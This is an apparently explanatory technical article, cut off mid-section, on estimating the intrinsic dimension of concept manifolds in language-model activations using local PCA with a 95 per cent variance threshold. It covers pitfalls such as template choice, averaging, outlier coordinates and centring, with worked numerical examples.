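# Estimating the intrinsic dimension of feature manifolds in neural networks with local PCA and a 95 per cent variance threshold

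## Background: activations, feature manifolds and dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates it takes to say where a point is within the set. A place on the Earth's surface takes two, latitude and longitude, even though the Earth sits in three-dimensional space. Robert Bennett coined the term in 1965 for collections of signals. Researchers who study neural networks now apply it to the vectors of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. When many inputs share a concept, such as the time of year, those vectors often seem to lie on a thin curved surface inside a space of thousands of dimensions. The surface is called a feature manifold. A common way to estimate its dimension is to pick one vector, gather its nearest neighbours, run a principal component analysis (PCA) on them, and count how many components it takes to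 account for 95 per cent of their variance. (A separate literature uses "intrinsic dimension" for the smallest number of parameters that one must adjust to fine-tune a model to a given standard, which is a property of a training problem and not of a set of vectors.)

### Activations and the concepts in them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then transforms these lists. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In several mid-sized models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension, D.

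Training determines what the individual coordinates of an activation vector represent, and a single coordinate seldom matches anything a person would recognise. But the activations must contain any information the network has computed about the text that later layers will use. If researchers can find where a concept is represented, they can read what the model has computed about it and try to change it.

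Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the hypothesis to a discovery about word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. "King" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same vector led from male words to female ones. The pattern was inconsistent even then, with one set of embeddings scoring 75 per cent on a test of such analogies and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

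The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis: high-level concepts are directions in the space of activations, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, put it informally. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, write it as a formula for an activation **h**:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{j \in J} a_j \mathbf{c}_j, \qquad a_j > 0, \qquad \mathbf{c}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}_j \approx 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

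Each **c** is the unit vector of one concept, each *a* is the strength of that concept in this input, and J is the short list of concepts present. In their example, "Paris" might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball". The directions are only nearly perpendicular because a model probably has many more concepts than coordinates, and a 4,096-dimensional space can have at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions.

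A good deal of evidence fits the idea that models represent features as single directions in activation space. Researchers have found such directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and adding or removing them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the stronger claim that all features are single directions almost certainly false for transformer language models, though it grants that directions approximate some features well.

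### Concepts that are not directions

A quantity can only grow or shrink along a single direction, but the days of the week form a cycle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts like this that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the resulting points. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that those models use the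 circles to do arithmetic on days and months.

Later papers describe more shapes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, embedded several hundred colour names with an OpenAI model and found a bent loop that follows the order of hues on the colour wheel. In the same paper, activations for the years 1900 to 1999 form a winding curve, and the rank correlation between a year and its position along the curve is above 0.99. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found colours on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, in Llama-3.1-8B. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, also report saddle shapes.

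The shape of a feature manifold affects what happens when researchers move a model's activation vectors. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small model trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The model's vectors for different car positions form a curve. When researchers moved a vector along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill, but when they moved it in a straight line between the vectors for two positions, the image became garbled on the way.

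The circles contradict only part of the linear hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that the usual definition combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add to one another and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A circle in its own plane contradicts only the first claim. The network can still add that plane's contribution to the rest of the activation, which makes an activation a sum of points on several manifolds. Engels and colleagues accept this reading of their result.

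### A circle in a 4,096-dimensional space

The definitions are easiest to follow on one idealised case. Suppose a network put the time of year on a perfect circle in a 4,096-dimensional space. Let **c** be the centre, *r* the radius, and **u** and **v** two perpendicular unit vectors. Every point of the circle is then

$$\mathbf{x}(\theta) = \mathbf{c} + r(\cos\theta \, \mathbf{u} + \sin\theta \, \mathbf{v})$$

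The ambient dimension D is 4,096, because writing down any of these points takes 4,096 numbers. The intrinsic dimension d is 1, because the angle θ alone fixes all of them. Between the two lies the span dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole set. For the circle it is 2: no straight line holds it, and the plane through **c** along **u** and **v** does. (Flat subspaces in this sense need not pass through the origin.)

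A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space when magnified enough around any of its points. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a tiny piece of it is nearly straight. The crossing in a figure of eight looks like an X at every magnification, so a figure of eight is not a manifold.

The tangent space at a point is the flat space that the manifold resembles near that point. At angle θ on the circle, it is the line in the direction −sin θ **u** + cos θ **v**. Mackey and colleagues pair it with the normal space, which consists of the D − d directions perpendicular to the tangent space. Moving in any of these directions leaves the manifold. The circle has 4,095 normal directions, of which one lies in the circle's plane and points to the centre, and the other 4,094 point out of the plane.

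Curvature is the rate at which the tangent space turns as one moves along the manifold. A circle of radius *r* has curvature 1/*r*, so larger circles curve less. After moving a short distance *s* along the circle, a point is about *s*²/(2*r*) from the tangent line at its starting point.

Real feature manifolds show a much wider gap between intrinsic and span dimension than the circle does. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages trace a twisting curve in the subspace these components span. The count alone determines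 a point's position on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, while the span dimension is about 6. The figure of 6 is approximate because the other 5 per cent of the variance lies outside this subspace; with real data, the span dimension always depends on how much variance is left out.

The character count does not lie along a straight line, but a simpler test would have missed this. A linear probe, a regression that predicts a quantity from the activation, recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, which would suggest a straight line.

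Gurnee and colleagues argue that a network represents a single number along a curve in six dimensions as a compromise, because one dimension is too few to keep 150 values distinct and 150 perpendicular directions would be wasteful. Modell and colleagues give a related reason, which is that layers work largely by linear operations, and a linear operation can read more functions of the underlying value from a curve that bends into more dimensions. In their construction, making every polynomial up to order *p* readable takes a curve that winds through *p* + 2 dimensions.

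Even the well-known circles formed by weekdays and months are probably not flat. Modell and colleagues plotted both loops from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that they rise and fall along the third, which the original two-dimensional plots did not show. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such loops from the regularity that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the time between them. For word embeddings trained on text with that regularity, the paper proves that a month's coordinates are sines and cosines of the time of year, at one cycle per year, then two, three and so on, with shrinking amplitude. The one-cycle pair alone would give a flat circle, but the paper's formula for the amplitudes implies that, with many evenly spaced dates, this pair holds at most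 about 61 per cent of the variance. The higher frequencies bend the loop into more dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1.

### Variance and principal components

PCA describes how a cloud of points spreads out in different directions. It starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. For *n* activations **x**₁ to **x**ₙ with mean **x̄**,

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}})(\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}})^{\top}$$

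With 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix C has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The variance of the point cloud along the direction of any unit vector **w** is **w**ᵀC**w**.

For most vectors, multiplying by C changes both length and direction. An eigenvector is a vector that keeps its line, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which C stretches it:

$$C\mathbf{w} = \lambda \mathbf{w}$$

For a covariance matrix, λ is the variance of the points along **w**. The principal components are the eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The first is the direction in which the cloud spreads most,

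$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \underset{\|\mathbf{w}\| = 1}{\arg\max} \ \mathbf{w}^{\top} C \mathbf{w}$$

and each later one is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The explained variance of the first *m* components is their share of the total:

$$\mathrm{EV}(m) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D}$$

When points are spread evenly around the whole circle, the variance is *r*²/2 along both **u** and **v**, and the other 4,094 eigenvalues are zero. One component explains 50 per cent of the variance and two explain 100 per cent, so any threshold above 50 per cent, including 95 per cent, gives 2, the circle's span dimension. Collecting more points does not change this result, because PCA on a whole data set measures the dimension of the flat subspace the data span. The same procedure gives 6 for the character-count curve.

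### Why the analysis has to be local

To estimate the intrinsic dimension, one applies PCA to a short arc of the circle. A short arc stays close to its tangent line, so nearly all the variance is along the tangent. Halving the arc's length cuts the variance along the tangent to about a quarter and the variance across it to about a sixteenth, so the tangent's share grows as the arc shrinks. Below some length, one component explains more than 95 per cent of the variance, and the estimated dimension is 1.

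Local PCA applies the same reasoning to a curved surface of any dimension. Within a small enough neighbourhood the manifold is close to its tangent space, so the number of components with substantial variance estimates d, and those components estimate the tangent directions. Mackey and colleagues use local PCA to estimate these directions. They take an activation's nearest neighbours from a stored collection, run PCA on them, and keep enough components to preserve a chosen fraction of the variance. They warn that accurate estimates require a very large collection, which can be prohibitive in high dimensions.

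### "Manifold" as a working assumption

The argument for short arcs assumes that there are points on them, which is a hypothesis for a trained network. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe that representations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, and they adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption that may be wrong.

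The assumption looks weakest for the weekday circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B. They then moved activations along it at constant speed in an early layer and found that the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They also looked for inputs whose activations would fall between the days. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words mostly shifted all seven days together and left the gaps between them empty.

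Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has something closer to seven separate states arranged in a circle. But Bhalla and colleagues, for example, saw token probabilities change smoothly as they moved activations from one day towards the next. Gupta and colleagues attribute such smooth results in earlier work to intervening in a late layer, close to the output, and they find abrupt steps when they intervene in an early layer. Their case seems stronger for weekdays, but a concept with only seven values is the most likely kind to appear as separate points, and they leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

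If the days of the week are represented as seven isolated points, their intrinsic dimension is 0, even though one can draw a curve through them. The nearest neighbours of a Tuesday activation may then be mostly other Tuesday activations. Local PCA would still return a number, but it would measure how the activation for "Tuesday" varies with the surrounding text, not how the seven days are arranged.

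## Choosing the activations that stand for a concept

An activation, such as one for "Tuesday", reflects many properties of its input at once, so the dimension that local PCA returns depends on which of these properties vary among the collected activations.

### Activations as sums of points on several manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues describe this with a model they call the additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept *i* has its own manifold Mᵢ, and a function fᵢ places the points of that manifold in activation space. An activation is then the sum

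$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

where S is the short list of concepts present in the input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because they can reason about it exactly, and they do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) make very similar assumptions in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that each feature occupies its own subspace and is zero on most inputs, and that an activation is the sum of the few features that are nonzero. They use "dimension" to mean the dimension of a feature's subspace (its span dimension), so a circle has dimension 2 in their paper, although its intrinsic dimension is 1.

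In a sum like this, the intrinsic dimensions add. Take the idealised circle for the time of year, and let three other properties vary along straight directions **a**₁, **a**₂ and **a**₃:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{c} + r(\cos\theta \, \mathbf{u} + \sin\theta \, \mathbf{v}) + t_1 \mathbf{a}_1 + t_2 \mathbf{a}_2 + t_3 \mathbf{a}_3$$

A point's position now takes four numbers to specify. A small neighbourhood looks like a four-dimensional ball, with about a quarter of the variance along the circle's tangent and a quarter along each of the other three directions. Three components explain only about 75 per cent of the variance, so reaching the 95 per cent threshold takes all four, and the estimated dimension is 4. The time of year still has intrinsic dimension 1, but local PCA is measuring the dimension of the whole sum.

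This holds only if the other properties vary enough and independently of the concept. If each *t* were a fixed function of θ, as temperature nearly is of the season, the points would still form a single curve. If each extra direction had a hundredth of the variance along the arc, the arc alone would account for 97 per cent of the total variance and the estimate would be 1.

The strength of a concept can also vary. Gurnee and colleagues note that every feature has a magnitude, so a one-dimensional feature manifold comes with all its scaled copies, shrinking towards the origin. If the manifold is a circle, these copies fill a disc, which has dimension 2.

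### Prompts from a template

The most direct way to stop other concepts from varying is to keep the rest of the text the same. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 150 prompts of the form "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", changed only the number, and recorded the activation of the last token at layer 19. They did the same with 99 ages, 199 years and about 900 colour codes. Under the additive model, everything that stays constant adds the same vector to each activation, and PCA removes that vector when it subtracts the mean. The remaining variation comes from the temperature and anything else that changes with the number, such as how many digits it has.

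Prompts built from a template often vary in more than the concept. The weekday prompts in the same collection also vary in clock time, which is how seven days yield 420 prompts. If only the day changed, there would be seven distinct points, because a network computes the same activation each time it processes the same text.

A second varying quantity can add a full dimension. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, wrote prompts about events, each with a starting date and a duration. They fitted a linear projection of the activations to both quantities and found a two-dimensional sheet, with duration along one axis and date along the other. The fit was much worse when they shuffled the labels. They looked only for these two quantities, so that set of activations has at least two dimensions.

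A fixed template shows the concept in only one context. Tiblias and colleagues also kept the same sentences about three people and three dates, and changed only the question at the end. When the question was who did something first, a circle best fitted the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token. When it was who was born in spring, separate clusters fitted them best. An analyst who used only one of these templates would conclude either that dates form a curve or that they form a few isolated groups. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover the geometry of concepts, argues that recovering this geometry requires seeing a concept in diverse contexts. Diverse contexts bring back the dimensions that the template removed, so a reasonable compromise is to measure the dimension within several templates separately and compare the results.

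### Sets drawn from ordinary text

Another option is to collect the activations of every token that has a label for the concept. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and labelled each token with the character count of its line so far. Tokens with a count of 42 still differ in word, topic and line width. Local PCA on these tokens would include that variation in its dimension estimate, along with the variation due to character count.

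*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives some idea of how much variation there is. The paper fits an idealised helix to a character-count manifold and measures how much of the variance it captures across all tokens, not only across the averages for each count. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix captured between 18 and 34 per cent of the variance in three versions of a model. The rest is partly due to spread among tokens with the same count, and partly because the real curve is not a perfect helix.

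A sparse autoencoder can supply the labels instead. A feature is active on an input when its direction is among the few that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation. The inputs on which one feature is active usually cover only part of a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues found one feature active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65. A range like this is a convenient size for local PCA, but its ends depend on how the autoencoder's training happened to divide the curve, and the other concepts in the text still vary.

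The features can also differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most, an average of 47 had no close match in another run. An analyst who defines a concept by one of these features may not be able to find the same inputs after retraining the autoencoder.

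Engels and colleagues rebuild each activation from a single group of related features. This removes most of the unrelated variation, but it also limits the dimension that local PCA can find. Usually only two of the character-count features are active at once, so the rebuilt points near a given count lie in a plane. Local PCA can find at most two dimensions there, even if the original activations have more.

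Another method uses no labels and selects the nearest neighbours of a single token's activation from a large set of activations. Researchers have applied local PCA this way to token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. The neighbours may share a word, a topic or a grammatical role, and they may come from several intersecting manifolds. The estimated dimension therefore describes the activations around that token, and attributing it to a concept requires a separate argument.

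*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sorted 120,000 activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, collected on ordinary web text, into 256 clusters and ran a 16-component PCA in each. Rebuilding new activations from up to 16 of these local subspaces at a time captured 84.0 per cent of the variance, compared with 74.5 per cent for a single 256-component PCA of the whole set. This shows that unlabelled activations have local structure, but combining many local subspaces for each activation fits the additive model better than the idea that each activation lies on one low-dimensional surface.

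### Differences between paired prompts

Subtracting one activation from another cancels whatever the two inputs share. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) paired each prompt with a desired and an undesired answer and subtracted the activations at the last token. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of these differences from the distances between each difference and its two nearest neighbours. They wanted to predict how well the average difference could steer a model. The dimension was a poor predictor, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39 in six models, whereas the ratio of the average difference to the spread within each class reached 0.69 to 0.82.

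The dimension of a set of differences can differ from that of the concept. If a concept is one direction and each pair differs by the same amount, all the differences are the same vector and the dimension is 0. On the idealised circle, the differences between dates exactly one month apart form a smaller circle, which has dimension 1. The differences between randomly chosen dates each depend on two angles, so they fill a disc, which has dimension 2.

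### Averages for each value

Many studies average the activations for each value of a concept and analyse the averages. If the rest of the text varies independently of the value, its contribution to every average tends towards the same constant vector, which PCA subtracts. Averaging *n* independent activations leaves 1/*n* of the unrelated variance. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the activations from only two or three requests for each software tool that a model can call, so a half or a third of that variance remains. This was enough to predict and change the model's choice of tool, but the remaining variance would affect a count of dimensions.

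However many activations go into them, *m* averages have at most *m* − 1 dimensions. PCA first subtracts the overall mean **μ̄** from each average **μ**ᵥ, and the results sum to zero:

$$\sum_{v=1}^{m} (\boldsymbol{\mu}_v - \bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}) = \mathbf{0}$$

The centred averages sum to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and *n* averages span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies this limit to its averages for 28 emotions, which span at most 27 dimensions, and warns that its results describe the subspace of those averages, not the full activation space. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) gives the same limit for concepts in arithmetic.

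Seven weekday averages cannot show more than six dimensions. If they were all equally far apart, with no order, PCA would give six equal eigenvalues. Five of these would explain only 83 per cent of the variance, so reaching the 95 per cent threshold would take all six. A result of 2 would therefore be informative, but a result of 6 would mean that the analysis had found no simpler structure.

Preprocessing the activations can also limit the estimated dimension. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reduces the activations to 64 principal components before averaging, so later estimates cannot exceed 64.

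Averaging also removes the spread of the individual activations. The 150 averages for character counts lie on a clean curve, but the individual activations are spread widely around it. Local PCA estimates the dimension of the curve when applied to the averages, but the dimension of everything that varies when applied to the individual activations.

### Layer and token position

The layer matters because a network builds its representation of a concept over several layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the character count in layer 2, and *Manifold Steering* uses layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B so that the model has finished computing the concept. Choosing the layer where an expected shape looks clearest biases the result towards that shape. It is safer to report the dimension at every layer, or to choose the layer with one set of prompts and measure the dimension with another.

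The choice of token raises a similar problem. The activation at the word "Tuesday" encodes the word as well as the day. *MAxBench* uses the token just before the concept word, where any information about the concept must come from the context. Tiblias and colleagues compared activations at the end of the date, the end of the prompt and the answer. In early layers, the structure was clearest at the date. In later layers, it also appeared at the later tokens, but with a worse fit. They suggest that later tokens accumulate more information from the context, which would also raise the measured dimension under the additive model.

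### Duplicates, length and distance

Text collections contain repeated passages, and in models that read from left to right, identical tokens with the same preceding text have identical activations. If 20 neighbours include only four distinct points, local PCA can find at most three dimensions. If all 20 are identical, the total variance is zero and the share of variance explained is undefined. Analysts should therefore remove exact duplicates before they search for neighbours. Near-duplicates, such as the same sentence with a different comma, are harder to handle because they also take the place of other neighbours, but removing exact duplicates leaves them in.

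The search also needs a definition of distance. Euclidean distance is the length of **x** − **y**. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between **x** and **y** as seen from the origin, and ignores their lengths. For vectors rescaled to length 1, the two give the same neighbours, since

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$$

Whether to use cosine similarity depends on whether the length of the activations should count. Mackey and colleagues point out that many models rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which is a reason to ignore length. Modell and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, cosine similarity reflects distance along the manifold. An analyst who finds neighbours by cosine similarity should also rescale the activations to the same length before running PCA. Otherwise, neighbours that point the same way can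 have very different lengths, and PCA will count length as another dimension.

Subtracting the overall mean first leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes every angle. Mackey and colleagues argue that the origin is special in these models because of the rescaling, which is a reason not to move it. The practical effect can be small. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the average tool vector before comparing angles, their predictions on one set of tasks improved in only one of five models, by at most four percentage points.

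### Coordinates with very large variance

Neither distance protects against a few coordinates far larger than the rest. If one coordinate has 20 times the combined variance of the others, it holds 20/21, or 95.2 per cent, of the total. The 95 per cent dimension is then 1, however the remaining variance is spread among the other 4,095 coordinates.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that between one and five coordinates dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In one layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. These dominant coordinates were not the most important to the models' predictions, and their values varied with a token's position and punctuation.

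The most extreme values are known in later work as massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, occur at a single token position, and hardly change from one input to another. A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates and that all but one have variance 1. If the remaining coordinate is near zero for 99 per cent of tokens and 3,000 for the other 1 per cent, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or about 89,000. This is about 22 times the variance of the other coordinates combined.

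Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in the middle layer of several models lies along the first principal component. They then repeated the measurement without the first token of each text, and again without special tokens, such as those that mark where a text begins.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
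| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For four of these five models, PCA on all tokens would give a 95 per cent dimension of 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first tokens cause this even though they make up little more than 1 per cent of the sample. The effect depends on the layer. In the small model Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance rises from 5 per cent in the embeddings to 93 per cent in layer 3, then falls to 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies the share stays near 4 or 5 per cent throughout, so training produces the effect.

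*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds a similar divide between models. Those with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, need only one or two components to explain between 50 and 90 per cent of the variance in their middle layers, while models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds at every depth. Delisle and Tan's result for Llama agrees with this only when they leave out the first token.

Dropping the first token is not always enough, so one can also drop activations with unusually large norms. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8 per cent of activations whose norms were more than five times the median, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. The cutoff needs checking in each layer. In layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75 to 8 per cent, but a cutoff of 20 times removed no activations.

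Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and then divides by its standard deviation. This keeps every token, but it also magnifies coordinates that barely vary. Some models do not need it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how a word's part of speech affects the activations of three small models and found nearly the same values with and without standardisation. Whitening gives every principal component of the whole set the same variance. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the 95 per cent dimension of the whitened set would therefore be 3,892 whatever the original variances were, so whitening is poorly suited to counting components.

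Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the first principal component from every activation. This is safe for a dimension estimate only when that component consists of the outlier coordinates. In a set of prompts about temperature, the first component may instead represent temperature, and subtracting it would remove the variation the estimate is meant to measure.

The harm outliers do to local PCA depends on the point set. If every activation comes from the same late position in a template, a massive activation is either absent or nearly constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. Outliers do more harm when an outlier coordinate varies among ordinary tokens, because it then also affects which activations are neighbours. The nearest neighbours of a Tuesday activation would be tokens with a similar value of that coordinate, whether or not they were related to Tuesday.

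## Computing the estimate, from neighbours to a count

The calculation starts from *n* activations, **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, each with D coordinates, after the analyst has dealt with duplicates and outliers. The analyst also sets the neighbourhood size *k* and the share of variance that the components must explain, here 95 per cent.

### The steps

1. Pick one activation **x**_b as the base point.

2. Measure the distance from **x**_b to every other activation and keep the *k* nearest, **y**₁ to **y**ₖ:

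$$\|\mathbf{y}_1 - \mathbf{x}_b\| \le \dots \le \|\mathbf{y}_k - \mathbf{x}_b\| \le \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_b\| \ \text{ for every other } \mathbf{x}_i$$

3. Subtract the mean of the neighbourhood from each neighbour:

$$\bar{\mathbf{y}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad \mathbf{z}_j = \mathbf{y}_j - \bar{\mathbf{y}}$$

4. Form the covariance matrix of the neighbourhood:

$$C_b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{z}_j \mathbf{z}_j^{\top}$$

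5. Find its eigenvalues and sort them from largest to smallest:

$$C_b \mathbf{w}_i = \lambda_i \mathbf{w}_i, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D \ge 0$$

6. Return the smallest number of eigenvalues that add up to at least 95 per cent of the total:

$$\hat{d}_b = \min\Big\{ q : \sum_{i=1}^{q} \lambda_i \ge 0.95 \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i \Big\}$$

7. Repeat for *m* base points. Report the fraction of them that gave each value, along with the mean or median:

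$$p(q) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{ b : \hat{d}_b = q \}$$

Published versions differ in small ways. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) includes the base point in its own neighbourhood, making *k* + 1 points, and divides by *k*. The divisor does not affect the count, because it scales every eigenvalue equally. Including the base point matters little unless *k* is very small.

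### Three points worked by hand

Take a neighbourhood of three points in the plane: (−3, 0.5), (0, −1) and (3, 0.5). Their mean is (0, 0), so step 3 leaves them where they are. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 9 + 0 + 9 & -1.5 + 0 + 1.5 \\ -1.5 + 0 + 1.5 & 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries are zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 6 and 0.5. The first explains 6/6.5, or 92.3 per cent, of the variance, which is less than 95 per cent, so the estimated dimension is 2. With a threshold of 90 per cent it would be 1.

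The three points lie on the parabola *y* = *x*²/6 − 1. If the parabola is the manifold, its intrinsic dimension is 1, but the 95 per cent threshold gives a count of 2 because the neighbourhood is wide enough that the bend accounts for 7.7 per cent of the variance. Moving the outer points inwards along the curve to *x* = −2 and *x* = 2 raises the first component's share to 96.4 per cent, which reduces the count to 1.

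### Which point to subtract

Step 3 subtracts the mean of the neighbourhood, but an analyst could also measure the spread around the base point or around the mean of the whole set. For any reference point **a**,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\mathbf{y}_j - \mathbf{a})(\mathbf{y}_j - \mathbf{a})^{\top} = C_b + (\bar{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{a})(\bar{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{a})^{\top}$$

The extra term acts like variance along the line from **a** to the neighbourhood mean. It vanishes only when **a** is that mean.

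If the base point is the middle one of the three, (0, −1), the neighbourhood mean lies one unit above it. Centring on the base point then raises the second eigenvalue from 0.5 to 1.5, and the first component's share falls to 80 per cent. If the base point is (−3, 0.5), the offset runs mostly along the curve, and the first component's share rises to 96.2 per cent. The 95 per cent dimension of the same three points is therefore 2 with the first base point and 1 with the second.

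In real activations, the base point also has its own unrelated variation, spread over many coordinates. Centring on the base point turns all of that variation into a single extra component.

Centring on the global mean causes a larger error. On the idealised circle of radius *r*, the global mean is the centre. An arc that reaches 0.1*r* to either side of its midpoint has a variance of about 0.0033*r*² along the tangent, while the offset from the centre adds about *r*². The count is 1, which is correct only by coincidence, because the counted component points towards the centre of the circle instead of along the curve. If the activations varied equally in nine more directions, the offset would still hold about 97 per cent of the total and the count would still be 1.

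Subtracting the global mean from the data first is harmless if the neighbour search uses Euclidean distance and the analyst still subtracts the local mean afterwards. The PCA function in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, subtracts the local mean itself when given a neighbourhood. According to scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, it centres each coordinate of its input but does not rescale it. A plain singular value routine does not centre the data, so an analyst using one has to carry out step 3 explicitly.

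### Singular values instead of a D × D matrix

With D = 4,096, the covariance matrix has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes in double precision. Almost all of it is redundant because *k* centred neighbours, like the averages for each value of a concept, span at most *k* − 1 dimensions. With 100 neighbours, at least 3,997 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are therefore zero.

The usual shortcut is to stack the centred neighbours as the rows of a *k* × D matrix Z and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD). This writes Z as a product in which U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is diagonal, with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal:

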